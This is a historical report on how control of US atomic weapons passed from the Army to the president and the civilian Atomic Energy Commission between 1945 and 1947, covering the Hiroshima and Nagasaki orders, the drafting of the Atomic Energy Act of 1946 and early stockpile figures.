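# Civilian control of atomic weapons and presidential custody under Truman

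## The bomb in August 1945: what it was, who held it and who could order its use

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from July 1945, when the US Army set off a test device in the New Mexico desert, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Historians call these years the atomic monopoly. During this period, Congress created a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, to make and keep the bombs. The armed forces asked to have custody back. President Harry Truman refused, and he reserved the decision to use the bomb for himself.

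People usually call the result civilian control, which is accurate but imprecise, because there are several kinds of control over a weapon. Ownership is legal title to it. Custody is legal and physical possession, with the duties of guarding, accounting for, inspecting and maintaining the weapon. Planning covers targets, crews and war plans. Use authority is the power to order an attack with the weapon in war.

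Law and practice can put custody of the bomb and the authority to order its use in different hands. An officer may guard a bomb without any right to drop it, and a president may order an attack with weapons that another agency stores. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Defense Department, treats the two as separate problems. Custody still affects use, because an order to attack achieves nothing if the holder of the bomb cannot deliver it in time, and a ban on attacks is more secure if the people who would carry out an attack have no bomb.

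In the last week of July 1945 the Army had all four powers. By the middle of August it had three.

Several officials appear throughout this report. Truman became president in April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died, and received his first full briefing on the bomb that month. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime programme to build the bomb. David Lilienthal was the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. James Forrestal, Secretary of the Navy in 1945, became the first Secretary of Defense in September 1947, and Kenneth Royall served under him as Secretary of the Army. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, were also important in the summer of 1945.

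### Cores, casings and the size of the stockpile

The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki was an egg-shaped steel device 60 inches across and 128 inches long. It weighed about 10,000 pounds and exploded with the force of roughly 21,000 tons of TNT, according to Burr's collection of primary documents, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005). Groves's report on the New Mexico test of the same design, reproduced in the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, gives about 13½ pounds of plutonium inside a sphere of some 5,000 pounds of high explosive. The explosive went off all around the plutonium and compressed it, causing it to fission. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and a gun-type mechanism that nobody had tested in a full explosion.

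In the stockpile that followed, every bomb came in two parts. The nuclear component was the removable fissile core, and the nonnuclear component was everything else: the casing, high explosive, fuses and wiring. The weapon could not produce a nuclear explosion until crews inserted the core. The two parts could be stored in different buildings or on different continents, and different agencies could hold them. Wainstein and colleagues think this separation eventually settled the dispute over custody, because it let officials divide the bomb and hand it over in stages.

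Few people had the skills to assemble a bomb. Wainstein and colleagues report that as late as early 1948 the United States could count on only two assembly teams, each able to prepare one bomb in 24 to 36 hours. At that pace, the two teams would have needed 25 to 38 days to prepare fifty bombs. Crews could not do the work far in advance because an assembled bomb did not stay ready for long. Stockpile figures for these years are therefore counts of bombs that trained crews could have made ready, given time.

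The number of bombs was among the most closely guarded facts in Washington. Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that created the Commission, complained in a 1949 speech that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes him as saying that only the commissioners, high-ranking officers "and a few others" knew. The figures are now public, and the table compares those in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* with the older count in Wainstein and colleagues, which begins in 1947.

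| Year | Built | Retired | Total, Department of Energy | Total, Wainstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |
| 1946 | 7 | 0 | 9 | – |
| 1947 | 4 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| 1948 | 43 | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| 1949 | 123 | 3 | 170 | 169 |
| 1950 | 264 | 135 | 299 | 290s |

The two series agree closely. They differ by six bombs in 1948, the number retired that year, so the older count probably still included the retired weapons. Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in the standard compendium of American historical statistics, gives much higher totals of 6, 11, 32, 110, 235 and 369 for the same six years. The Energy Department's figures are preferable because they come from the agency that inherited the weapons programme, and because each year's total equals the previous total plus bombs built minus bombs retired.

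The arsenal was tiny for most of the monopoly, with two bombs at the end of 1945 and thirteen at the end of 1947. It grew quickly only in 1948 and 1949, as the monopoly neared its end.

### From a standing order to the president's order

Custody of the bomb began on 13 July 1945, three days before the New Mexico test, when Groves's deputy, General Thomas Farrell, signed a receipt for the plutonium and handed it to Louis Slotin, the scientist in charge of assembling the core. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) treats the receipt as the first formal transfer of an atomic weapon's nuclear component, from the laboratory at Los Alamos to the Army. It is less clear when authority to order the bomb's use began, and uncertain whether any president approved even the test. Anders (1988), in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, found the evidence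 from Groves and his subordinate Kenneth Nichols inconclusive and raised the possibility that the test went ahead without any presidential action.

Britain also had a formal say, because in the wartime Quebec Agreement it and the United States had each promised not to use the bomb against third parties without the other's consent. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, the group of officials and scientists that Stimson chaired to advise on the bomb, recommended revoking that clause. Burr takes this as a sign that Americans wanted sole control over the bomb's use before they had ever used it.

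According to Burr, senior commanders of the Army Air Forces asked Marshall for formal authority to attack Japan because they were apparently reluctant to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city. Marshall was then with Truman and Stimson at the Allied conference in Potsdam, outside Berlin. Groves drafted the order in Washington and sent it to Marshall, who replied that Stimson had approved it. General Thomas Handy, acting for Marshall in Washington, signed it on 25 July.

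In *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, dated 25 July, Handy (1945) directed the commander of the strategic air forces to drop the first "special bomb" on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August. The next paragraph reads: "Additional bombs will be delivered on the above targets as soon as made ready". The order sets no limit on the number of bombs, and under it field commanders could drop a second one without further approval from Washington. Handy issued the directive with the approval of "the Secretary of War and of the Chief of Staff". It mentions Truman once, in a paragraph that reserves to him and Stimson the release of information about the weapon, so commanders did need clearance to issue a press statement about the bomb.

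Historians have long disagreed about how much of this Truman decided, and Burr summarizes their positions. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that Truman made a real choice among forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption, inherited from Roosevelt's administration, that the bomb would and should be used. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, holds that the decision amounted to leaving existing plans alone. At a minimum, the documents support the view in an essay on the history website Not Even Past that Truman did not step in to stop a process that already had enormous momentum when he took office. Groves described the president's part as "one of noninterference".

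The order delegated so much that officers on the island of Tinian and men in an aircraft decided the day and the city of the Nagasaki bombing. On 9 August, three days after Hiroshima, the second bomber set out for Kokura, which had a large arsenal. Various problems ruled that city out, and the crew went on to Nagasaki. At least 39,000 people died there immediately, after at least 70,000 at Hiroshima. Bernstein and Sherwin argue that if the leaders in Washington had kept tight control of delivery instead of leaving it to Groves, the second attack might never have happened, since one bomb and the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough to bring surrender. Robert Maddox answers that it took a second bomb to keep Japanese hardliners from explaining the first one away.

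On 10 August Groves wrote to Marshall that the next implosion bomb was ahead of schedule. He could ship it on 12 or 13 August, and the air force could drop it in the first good weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote at the foot of the memorandum: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman did so because he found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people "too horrible" and did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

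Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, reads the note as reflecting Truman's claim to personal control over any further use. The exact sequence of events that day is unclear, and the evidence for the order is only a handwritten line and a diary entry, but the two come from different men and agree. They record that until 10 August another bomb would be dropped unless Washington intervened, and that from then on dropping one required an express order from Washington.

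Truman's order of 10 August stopped the dropping of atomic bombs, but the Army went on preparing the next one. According to Groves's records, as related in the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* (2023), Groves suggested delaying shipment of the third core to give Tokyo time to surrender, and Marshall agreed to wait until noon on 13 August. No word had come from Japan by then, and Groves could not reach Stimson or Marshall. Neither Groves nor Handy believed he had the authority to hold the shipment any longer, but Groves held it anyway and said that he was exceeding his instructions.

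The story makes its source look good, so it should be treated with some caution. Wellerstein points out that Groves later tried to take credit for ending the attacks, but papers from the time show him working to have the next bomb ready as early as possible. On 13 August General John Hull, a war planner, and Colonel L. E. Seeman, one of Groves's associates, also talked by telephone about using further bombs to support landings on the Japanese coast.

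Truman had not renounced the weapon either. Around midday on 14 August, while still waiting for Japan's answer, he met a British diplomat, John Balfour, who reported the conversation to London. The National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) describes Truman as saying "sadly" that he had "no alternative" but to order an atomic bomb dropped on Tokyo. Japan's surrender arrived a few hours later.

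### What Truman thought he had approved

In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Wellerstein argues that the stop order was Truman's first properly informed decision about the bomb, because Truman had misunderstood what the Army was about to do. Wellerstein had already argued in *A “purely military” target?* (2018) that Truman took Hiroshima for some kind of military installation, not realizing it was a city with a base in it.

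Groves wanted Kyoto, the old capital, to be the first target. Stimson wanted it off the list and took the matter to Truman, who backed him at Potsdam on 24 July. The next day Truman wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors", not at women or children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein takes these lines at face value, which most historians have found hard to do. He argues that Stimson, determined to save Kyoto, overstated the contrast with Hiroshima, and that Truman came away believing he had chosen a military base over a city.

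Other evidence is consistent with this account. Truman's public announcement called Hiroshima a military base, which on this account was an honest mistake. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility* cites two more pieces of evidence: Stimson's notes of his briefings never indicate that he told Truman civilians would die, and a sample announcement prepared for the president named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target. Wellerstein also told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he has seen no contemporary evidence that Truman saw the strike order, although most historians assume that he did.

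Truman may not have expected a second bomb so soon after the first. The schedule Stimson showed him on 24 July listed the first bomb "of tested type" as ready about 6 August and the second about 24 August. It left out the untested uranium bomb, which was due at almost the same time as the first plutonium bomb. A reader who did not know there were two designs would have expected one attack in early August and then a gap of more than two weeks.

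Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, dates Truman's discovery to 8 August, when Stimson briefed him on the destruction of Hiroshima. The Nagasaki mission was already in motion by then, and Truman had no warning of it. His order of 10 August came from shock and fear that he had lost control of the weapon. Wellerstein attributes much of Truman's later conduct to the same shock and fear, including his rebuff to military leaders in July 1948, when he told them that the bomb was not a military weapon.

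Parts of this argument are older than the book. Bernstein and Richard Frank had argued that the journal entry showed either that Truman did not understand the bomb's power or that he was deceiving himself about the targets. Bernstein had also read "all those kids" as a belated recognition of what the bomb did to civilians. Wellerstein adds a simpler explanation, that Truman was honestly mistaken about a place. This fits the evidence better than ignorance of the bomb's power, because Truman had been told how powerful it was. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), which was used to brief the president in April, put each bomb at 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, and the report of the test reached Truman four days before he wrote the entry.

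But there is real evidence on the other side. On 6 June, seven weeks before Potsdam, Stimson told Truman of his doubts about bombing cities and killing civilians, and also raised the difficulty of finding targets for the atomic bomb. If Truman remembered that conversation, he had reason to ask what sort of place Hiroshima was. Stimson's diary for 24 July also records a different argument for sparing Kyoto from the one in Truman's journal, namely that destroying the city would embitter the Japanese and push them towards the Russians. Wellerstein infers the misleading contrast between a city and a base, chiefly from what Truman wrote afterwards.

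In December 1945 Truman drafted a speech for a dinner of journalists in which he called the bombing "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make". He recalled weighing a quarter of a million young Americans against "a couple of Japanese cities", and being unable to avoid thinking of women and children. If this describes his thinking at Potsdam, he knew then that the bomb would be used on cities and would kill civilians. But he wrote the draft four months after the bombing, so it is poor evidence of what he thought in July. The National Security Archive notes that he claimed more responsibility than the documents support, and that his casualty figure far exceeded the roughly 31,000 that Marshall had estimated in June.

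The remark about Tokyo is harder to reconcile with the thesis. Four days after the horror that Wallace recorded, Truman was ready, however sadly, to use the bomb again, this time on the Japanese capital. Japan's first offer of surrender had arrived on 10 August, the day of the stop order. The offer gives another motive for stopping, since there was little sense in burning a city while its government was negotiating, and it would explain why Truman considered bombing again when the answer was late. The two motives are compatible, and neither Wallace's diary nor Marshall's note shows which mattered more.

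Reviewers have been warmer about the book than this might suggest. In *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder, a former intelligence official, finds its case about the targets strong. Truman's assent to the target list seems to him a clear example of deciding without choosing. So he is surprised that the book omits Warner Schilling's well-known article on the hydrogen bomb, which described presidents as making the smallest decision that keeps their options open. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* calls the argument about 1945 the book's most original and provocative. Ross also thinks the book moves rather briskly through 1945 to 1950, the years when the shock of August would have had to affect policy. Wellerstein himself says that there are only interpretations here, and that he tries to mark where he makes a leap.

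The view that Truman misunderstood Hiroshima is plausible, and better supported than the older view that he weighed invasion against the bomb and chose the bomb. The claim that the shock governed his conduct for the next seven years needs evidence from those years. Marshall's note is enough to establish that authority to use the bomb shifted to the president, whether or not either claim is true.

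The note changed nothing else. The Army still owned the bombs, stored them and planned for their use, even after Japan surrendered. Groves's organisation, the Manhattan Engineer District, held the bombs through the autumn of 1945 and nearly all of 1946, as the stockpile grew from two weapons to nine. According to the Department of Defense, the Army handed them over to the new Atomic Energy Commission in the last few weeks of 1946, under the Atomic Energy Act that Congress had passed that summer. In talks over the transfer that December, the Army asked to keep some of the bombs and fissile material in its own storage, but the Commission saw no need to decide yet.

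## Writing the Atomic Energy Act, October 1945 to August 1946

The Army held the bomb at the end of the war because it had built the weapon, in secret and under wartime powers. A peacetime programme needed a law, and the War Department started writing one before Hiroshima. Kenneth Royall, then a brigadier general in the department, drafted a bill with William Marbury, a private lawyer consulted by the department. They took it to the Interim Committee on 19 July 1945, three days after the New Mexico test.

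The minutes of the Interim Committee (1945) record an early version of the later public dispute in Congress. The draft set up a nine-member commission that included two Army and two Navy officers. Vannevar Bush, head of the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted only civilians. Royall replied that the field was mostly military and that Congress would act sooner if the membership reflected this. George Harrison, chairing in Stimson's absence, thought a military advisory board would protect the services well enough, provided the president could also turn the whole field over to them in war or a threatened emergency. Groves suggested including some members who had military experience but would not represent the services.

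They agreed on most of the rest. Commissioners would receive a daily allowance instead of a salary, so that the posts would not attract political pressure. A salaried administrator and a deputy would run the programme, and Groves wanted the administrator to work under general rules without needing the commission's approval for each decision. Bush found the censorship provisions too broad, and Conant worried about the commission's sweeping powers over university research. Other scientists made both complaints much more forcefully in October.

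### The May-Johnson bill

Representative Andrew May of Kentucky, chairman of the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the revised bill on 3 October 1945. Truman sent Congress a message the same day urging support. The bill kept the part-time commission and the full-time administrator and deputy. According to the Department of Defense, serving officers could sit on the commission and fill both full-time posts. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a narrower provision, under which officers could hold those two posts only if the president declared a threat to security. On either account, a general could have run the programme day to day under a part-time commission. Another clause required the administrator to keep his deputy fully informed, and critics suspected that the drafters intended one job for an Army officer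 and the other for a Navy officer.

May allowed a single day of public hearings, on 9 October. Groves, Bush and Conant all spoke for the bill. They testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control of atomic power could prevent its misuse, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Isaiah Bowman of Johns Hopkins University added that "the war is not over, only the military phase of it".

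Many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories were angry about the bill and its hasty handling. Edward Condon, Leo Szilard and Harold Urey called the one-day hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby Congress, and the scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, joined the campaign. But Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, accepted the bill with some misgivings, and so did Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence.

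May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson warned that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. Scientists had reason to worry about the penalties for sharing atomic information, which the National WWII Museum puts at up to five years in prison or a fine of up to $100,000, though accounts differ. TIME reported that scientists thought the bill's secrecy reflected the Army's view of the atom as primarily a weapon of war.

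Szilard also brought a petition from Chicago and Oak Ridge with a better argument. The petitioners wrote that neither the commission nor the administrator would answer to the president or anyone else for policy, and that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review" because its own security rules could hide what it did. Royall and Marbury had wanted experts to run atomic energy with little political interference, so their draft gave commissioners indefinite terms and limited the president's power to dismiss them. Under that draft, even an entirely civilian commission could have been beyond the control of elected officials.

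People supported civilian control for different reasons. The lawyer Byron Miller, quoted by the Department of Defense, wrote in 1948 that many saw a simple choice between war and peace, while others wanted to stop "brass hat" abuse of a precious asset. He said many scientists mainly wanted to escape arbitrary decisions by officers who took little interest in understanding their work.

Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan held up the bill in the Senate. John Snyder, who directed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, gave Truman an analysis of its faults, including its neglect of research into peaceful uses. Truman then withdrew his support before the end of the year. Snyder's advice and the public campaign are enough to explain the change, and they give no direct support to Wellerstein's thesis that the shock of the bombing in August governed Truman's later conduct. Two months after the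 bombing, Truman was asking Congress to hurry through a bill that War Department lawyers had written and that he may not have read closely.

In September the Evening Post, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *USE OF ATOMIC ENERGY* (1945) that Vandenberg had proposed a joint committee of Congress to study the bomb, and that Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, had introduced a bill for federal control with no private exploitation. Vandenberg's proposal failed, but McMahon persuaded the Senate to create a special committee and became its chairman. Its members spent much of November and December learning physics, with Condon as their adviser. On 20 December McMahon introduced a new bill with five full-time commissioners and no exemption allowing serving officers to join them. The bill gave custody of the weapons to the commission instead of the Army.

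### The case for the War Department

Groves opposed McMahon's bill. According to Atomic Archive, he objected that security was weak, the armed forces had too small a part, full-time posts would attract less eminent people than part-time ones, and civilians would have custody of the bombs. Several of these objections were good, though they can also be read as an attempt to keep his own authority.

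A part-time commission could include the heads of universities and large companies, who might give a few days a month to a public board but would seldom leave their jobs for it. Bush and Conant, who wanted no military officers on the commission, had agreed that members should receive no salary. Groves's preference for a strong administrator also came from experience. He had run the Manhattan Project that way and produced two types of bomb in under three years, a record the Department of Defense thinks the military could be proud of.

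Royall's argument for speed looks stronger in hindsight than it did to the scientists. The Army could keep the plants running after the surrender, but it could hardly make long-term plans for them until Congress decided who would own them. Congress took ten months to decide, and the new commission did not take over for another five. Wellerstein (2013) finds in *Liminal 1946* that the wartime enterprise had decayed appreciably by the time Lilienthal became chairman. A law passed in October 1945 might have prevented some of that decay.

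Groves had a practical case for military custody. The armed forces would have to carry out any atomic attack, and under McMahon's bill they would first have to collect the bombs from another agency. Assembly was already slow, and in a crisis the added delay could matter. The Army also had storage sites and trained staff, while a civilian agency would have to build up its own staff or borrow the Army's.

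The War Department could also fairly complain about the slogans. McMahon presented the dispute as a choice between military and civilian control. Yet the May-Johnson bill also provided for civilian control, and two of the country's most senior civilian scientists had testified for it. But the department did not answer the Chicago and Oak Ridge petition. Even someone who accepted all of Groves's points about efficiency could object to giving one administrator so much power under a part-time board that a president could not easily remove.

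### The spy scare and the return of the military

TIME reported in *THE CONGRESS* that by early 1946 the senators on McMahon's committee all wanted to keep the secret of the bomb, even though scientists insisted there was none, and were arguing over whether civilians or the military should guard it.

Then, in February, the press learned of Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa who had defected with evidence of a spy ring in Canada. Wellerstein writes that Groves himself leaked the story. The ring did not much alarm Groves, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered really important, but the news badly hurt the campaign against secrecy. McMahon called Groves, the FBI director J. Edgar Hoover and Secretary of State James Byrnes into a closed session, where Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about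 the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents.

When the committee rewrote the bill that spring, it changed the title of the section "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and created a legal category of secret called restricted data. According to Wellerstein, this was the last of several awkward attempts to let the commission enforce secrecy without making information secret in itself.

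The other large change was the Vandenberg amendment, which set up the Military Liaison Committee. Vandenberg said it would not be satisfactory to have "anywhere a single closed door" to that committee or to the one Congress was creating for itself. He seems to have wanted the armed forces fully informed but civilians in charge. He had held up the War Department's bill in the autumn, and in the summer he fought to keep officers off the commission. In Wellerstein's judgment, the April changes satisfied the War Department and most of those who had thought the bill too lax.

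The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June after little more than two hours of debate, as TIME reported. House members added FBI investigations of everyone with access to restricted data, raised the maximum penalty for espionage to death, and gave one seat on the commission to a representative of the military. The House passed this version on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. In the conference that reconciled the two texts, the senators refused the military seat, and TIME credits Vandenberg with leading them. The House gave way on the seat and lost most of its other amendments, but the FBI investigations and the death penalty stayed. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

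| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Nine members, part-time | Five members, full-time | Five members, full-time |
| Serving officers | Eligible for the commission and both top executive posts | No exemption to let them serve as commissioners | One must direct military application; none may be a commissioner |
| Military Liaison Committee | No | No | Yes |
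| Secrecy | Prison and heavy fines | Section on "Dissemination of Information" | Restricted data, with death as the maximum penalty |

Groves was right that Soviet spies were after the bomb. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner, an Army codebreaker, made a breakthrough in decrypting wartime Soviet cables and found a list of scientists at Los Alamos in one from 1944. But Soviet agents had obtained the list while the Army was in charge of security, so the cable was better evidence for guarding the secret closely than for having the Army guard it.

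### What the Act provided

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946), the president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent. They could hold no other job, and he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. All the first terms expired after two years, in August 1948. Later terms lasted five years and ended one at a time. A general manager, also appointed by the president, carried out the executive work the Commission assigned him.

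Congress did not explicitly require the commissioners to be civilians. It used the words "from civilian life" only for the nine-member General Advisory Committee, which advised the Commission on scientific and technical matters. Serving officers could not join the Commission because of the ban on other employment, together with an older statute that stopped active officers from taking civil posts. Congress waived the older statute only for the director of the Division of Military Application, who had to be a member of the armed forces. An officer therefore headed the division that dealt with weapons, one of the Commission's four. People with a military past could still become commissioners, as did Lewis Strauss, a rear admiral who was one of the first five.

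The Commission owned all the fissile material in the country, and private owners received compensation. A laboratory or hospital could use some of it, but never enough for a bomb, and the Commission kept title. The Commission also owned the plants that made fissile material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The president was to transfer all existing atomic weapons and their parts to the Commission.

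Section 6 also made it unlawful for any "person" to make, transfer or acquire an atomic weapon unless the Commission authorized it. As defined at the end of the Act, "person" includes "the United States or any agency thereof", except the Commission itself. The ban on acquiring a bomb without authorization therefore applied to the Army and Navy as much as to a private company.

In return the services received a strong right to be heard. The Secretaries of War and the Navy decided the size of the Military Liaison Committee and chose its members. The Commission had to consult the committee on every matter the committee considered related to military applications, including the manufacture, use and storage of bombs. The two bodies had to keep each other informed, so the committee had to tell the Commission about all the atomic work of the two departments. If the committee objected to something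 the Commission did or failed to do, it could go to the two secretaries. Either secretary could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final.

Congress oversaw the Commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. All bills mainly about atomic energy went to the committee. It could hire experts and compel witnesses to appear, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed" of the Commission's activities.

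The secrecy rules covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissile material and its use for power. These data were restricted unless the Commission decided that publishing them would do no harm. The definition did not depend on who produced the data, so it could cover a university physicist's own work on bombs even if the physicist had never seen a government document.

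The penalties depended on intent:

- Someone who disclosed restricted data meaning to injure the United States could receive death or life imprisonment, but only if the jury recommended it.
- Someone who meant to give an advantage to a foreign nation faced up to twenty years and a $20,000 fine.
- Someone who merely had reason to believe that the data would serve either purpose faced up to ten years and a $10,000 fine.

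No prosecution could begin unless the Attorney General expressly directed it. The Commission could not give foreign countries information even on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against the bomb existed. This condition reflected the plan for international control then before the United Nations.

The scientists did well on research, because the Act directed the Commission to support work in private and public institutions. The National WWII Museum concludes that they also succeeded in their broader mission and that the restrictions on sharing knowledge were relaxed. Its conclusion about secrecy is hard to accept, because the Act allowed spies to be executed, whereas the bill the scientists had first opposed threatened them with prison.

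### Section 6 and the order to attack

The Act allowed the president to direct the Commission "from time to time" to deliver fissionable materials or weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems ...". He could also direct it to authorize the services to make or acquire atomic weapons themselves. The Commission could produce bombs only with the president's "express consent and direction", which he had to give at least once a year.

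Civilian custody was therefore a default that a president could change by order, without a vote of Congress or the commissioners' consent. In July 1945 Harrison had wanted a president to be able to turn atomic energy over to the military in war or a threatened emergency. Congress went further for the weapons, allowing the president to transfer them without an emergency.

*US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on the website The President and the Bomb, argues that the Act's passage on delivering weapons concerns custody and not use. People are therefore mistaken, it argues, when they cite the Act, as they often do, as the only formal statutory basis for a president's authority to launch nuclear weapons. The text supports this reading, because "use" there describes the purpose of a delivery, and a president could deliver bombs for storage or a test as well as for war. Congress did not give the president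 alone the power to order an attack, and it did not forbid officers who had already received weapons from using them without a further order.

If a president had delivered ten bombs to the air forces for the defence of the country and attached no other condition, the Act would not have clearly barred a general from dropping one on his own authority. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the Act's words "as he deems necessary" limited the weapons to the purpose the president had in mind, so that an attack he had not approved would exceed the terms of the delivery. But that argument would depend on what the president had written in his order. The president's position as commander in chief under the Constitution, and the practice Marshall had recorded in his note of 10 August 1945, gave a firmer basis for stopping the general.

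Section 6 restrained use indirectly. While the Commission held the bombs, the armed forces could not drop one until the president ordered the Commission to deliver it to them. This restraint would last only as long as presidents chose to leave the bombs with the Commission.

### Which civilians, and what they could know

Truman (1948) later said the Act followed the principle that "a free society places the civil authority above the military power". That is a good reason for a president to command generals, but it does not explain why a separate agency should keep the bombs. The Army was already under civil authority, as Stimson was a civilian, like the Secretary of the Navy. Congress therefore took atomic weapons from a civilian secretary as well as from his officers when it removed them from the War Department.

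The president gained more power under the act than any other civilian. He chose the commissioners and their general manager. Every year he decided how much fissile material the country would make and whether the Commission could build bombs with it. He settled appeals from the armed forces, and he alone could direct the Commission to hand over weapons. The May-Johnson bill would have given many of these powers to an administrator and a board with indefinite terms. The commissioners gained great power over industry and research, but their role with weapons was closer to that of trustees.

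The Act took ownership of the bomb from the military, and custody as well unless a president gave it back. Officers still directed the Commission's weapons division, had a right to know nearly everything the Commission did about weapons, and could appeal to the White House. They also kept full control of war planning, since the Act gave the Commission no say in targets.

The Act gave Congress a legal right to information, but only through the eighteen members of the Joint Committee. The Commission had to keep the committee informed of its own activities. Congress placed no similar duty on the War and Navy Departments, so they could keep a war plan from the committee. Congress had also lacked information when it wrote the law. Roosevelt had made the Quebec Agreement with Britain without showing it to the Senate, and McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that if the senators had seen it, "there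 would have been no McMahon Act".

The public learned the least. Anyone could read the published reports that the Commission had to make to Congress every January and July, but the number of bombs was restricted data because it was information about the manufacture of weapons. In 1949 McMahon complained about this secrecy, which his own Act protected.

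## How the Commission and the armed forces shared the bomb, 1947 to early 1948

Truman carried out the Act on the last day of 1946 with *Executive Order 9816* (1946), which transferred "all atomic weapons and parts thereof" to the Commission from midnight, along with all fissile material and the plants that made it. The Army's request to keep some of the bombs therefore lapsed. The order's paragraph on the Manhattan Engineer District's other property and records let the Secretary of War ask to keep particular items, with Truman deciding if the Commission objected, but the paragraph on weapons included no such procedure.

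When the programme passed overnight from the Manhattan District to the Commission, its workforce stayed the same. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) reported that in December 1946 the district had more than 5,000 direct employees and its contractors more than 50,000. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), gives a lower figure of 38,000 for the contractors. The Commission's Washington office had about a dozen people. Truman moved the district's civilian staff to the Commission and told the services to keep lending it officers and men. Hewlett and Duncan think the programme would have collapsed in January 1947 without the officers who ran its field offices, most of whom were expecting new assignments.

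### The Senate fight over Lilienthal

The five commissioners were already at work, but the Senate had not confirmed them. Hearings opened on 27 January 1947, in the first Congress that Republicans had controlled since 1933. Most of the opposition to Lilienthal had little to do with atomic weapons. He had been chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that produced electricity and developed the region, and he had stopped Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee from using its jobs for patronage. McKellar spent weeks trying to prove that Lilienthal had sheltered Communists at the agency. Senator Robert Taft of Ohio, a contender for the Republican presidential nomination, called Lilienthal "a typical power-hungry bureaucrat". Hewlett and Duncan also see anti-Semitism in the opposition, citing McKellar's questions about Lilienthal's parents.

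The military's role came up on the first day. Vandenberg asked how often Lilienthal had consulted Groves, and Lilienthal admitted that they had not met since the transfer. Senator Eugene Millikin asked whether members of the Military Liaison Committee attended all the Commission's meetings. Lilienthal had never considered the idea and thought it impractical. Vandenberg objected to "a single closed door" during this exchange. He softened his objection the next day, explaining that he expected the officers to attend only when they thought it necessary.

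The Senate members of the Joint Committee approved Lilienthal by eight votes to one on 10 March, but on the Senate floor the debate widened to include the Act itself. Homer Capehart of Indiana suggested returning the whole program to the Army. Taft was receptive, and remarked that civilians had tried to build the Panama Canal before the Army had to finish it. On 3 April the Senate rejected, by 52 votes to 38, a motion by John Bricker of Ohio to send the nominations back to the committee. Hewlett and Duncan call this vote decisive, though eight senators changing sides would have reversed it. The Senate confirmed the nominees six days later.

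The fight took up most of the commissioners' first three months. In early March Lilienthal was still apologizing to the Military Liaison Committee for the delay in calling their first meeting, and the Commission and the committee did not begin to meet regularly until April.

### The briefing of 3 April 1947

Lilienthal and his colleagues brought Truman a short report at the White House on the state of the programme, with the number of bombs left blank. Lilienthal said the number aloud as the president read. The report continued, "None of these bombs is assembled." The civilian teams that used to assemble bombs had broken up, and the military teams had not finished their training. Lilienthal thought Truman looked grim and grey. The president asked what the Commission proposed to do, and Lilienthal had just begun to answer when the press secretary came in with the result of the Senate vote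 on Bricker's motion.

Hewlett and Duncan omit the number because such figures were still secret when they wrote. The stockpile grew from nine bombs to thirteen during 1947, so Truman probably heard a number in that range. The number may have been lower, since Lilienthal counted only bombs for which every necessary part was available.

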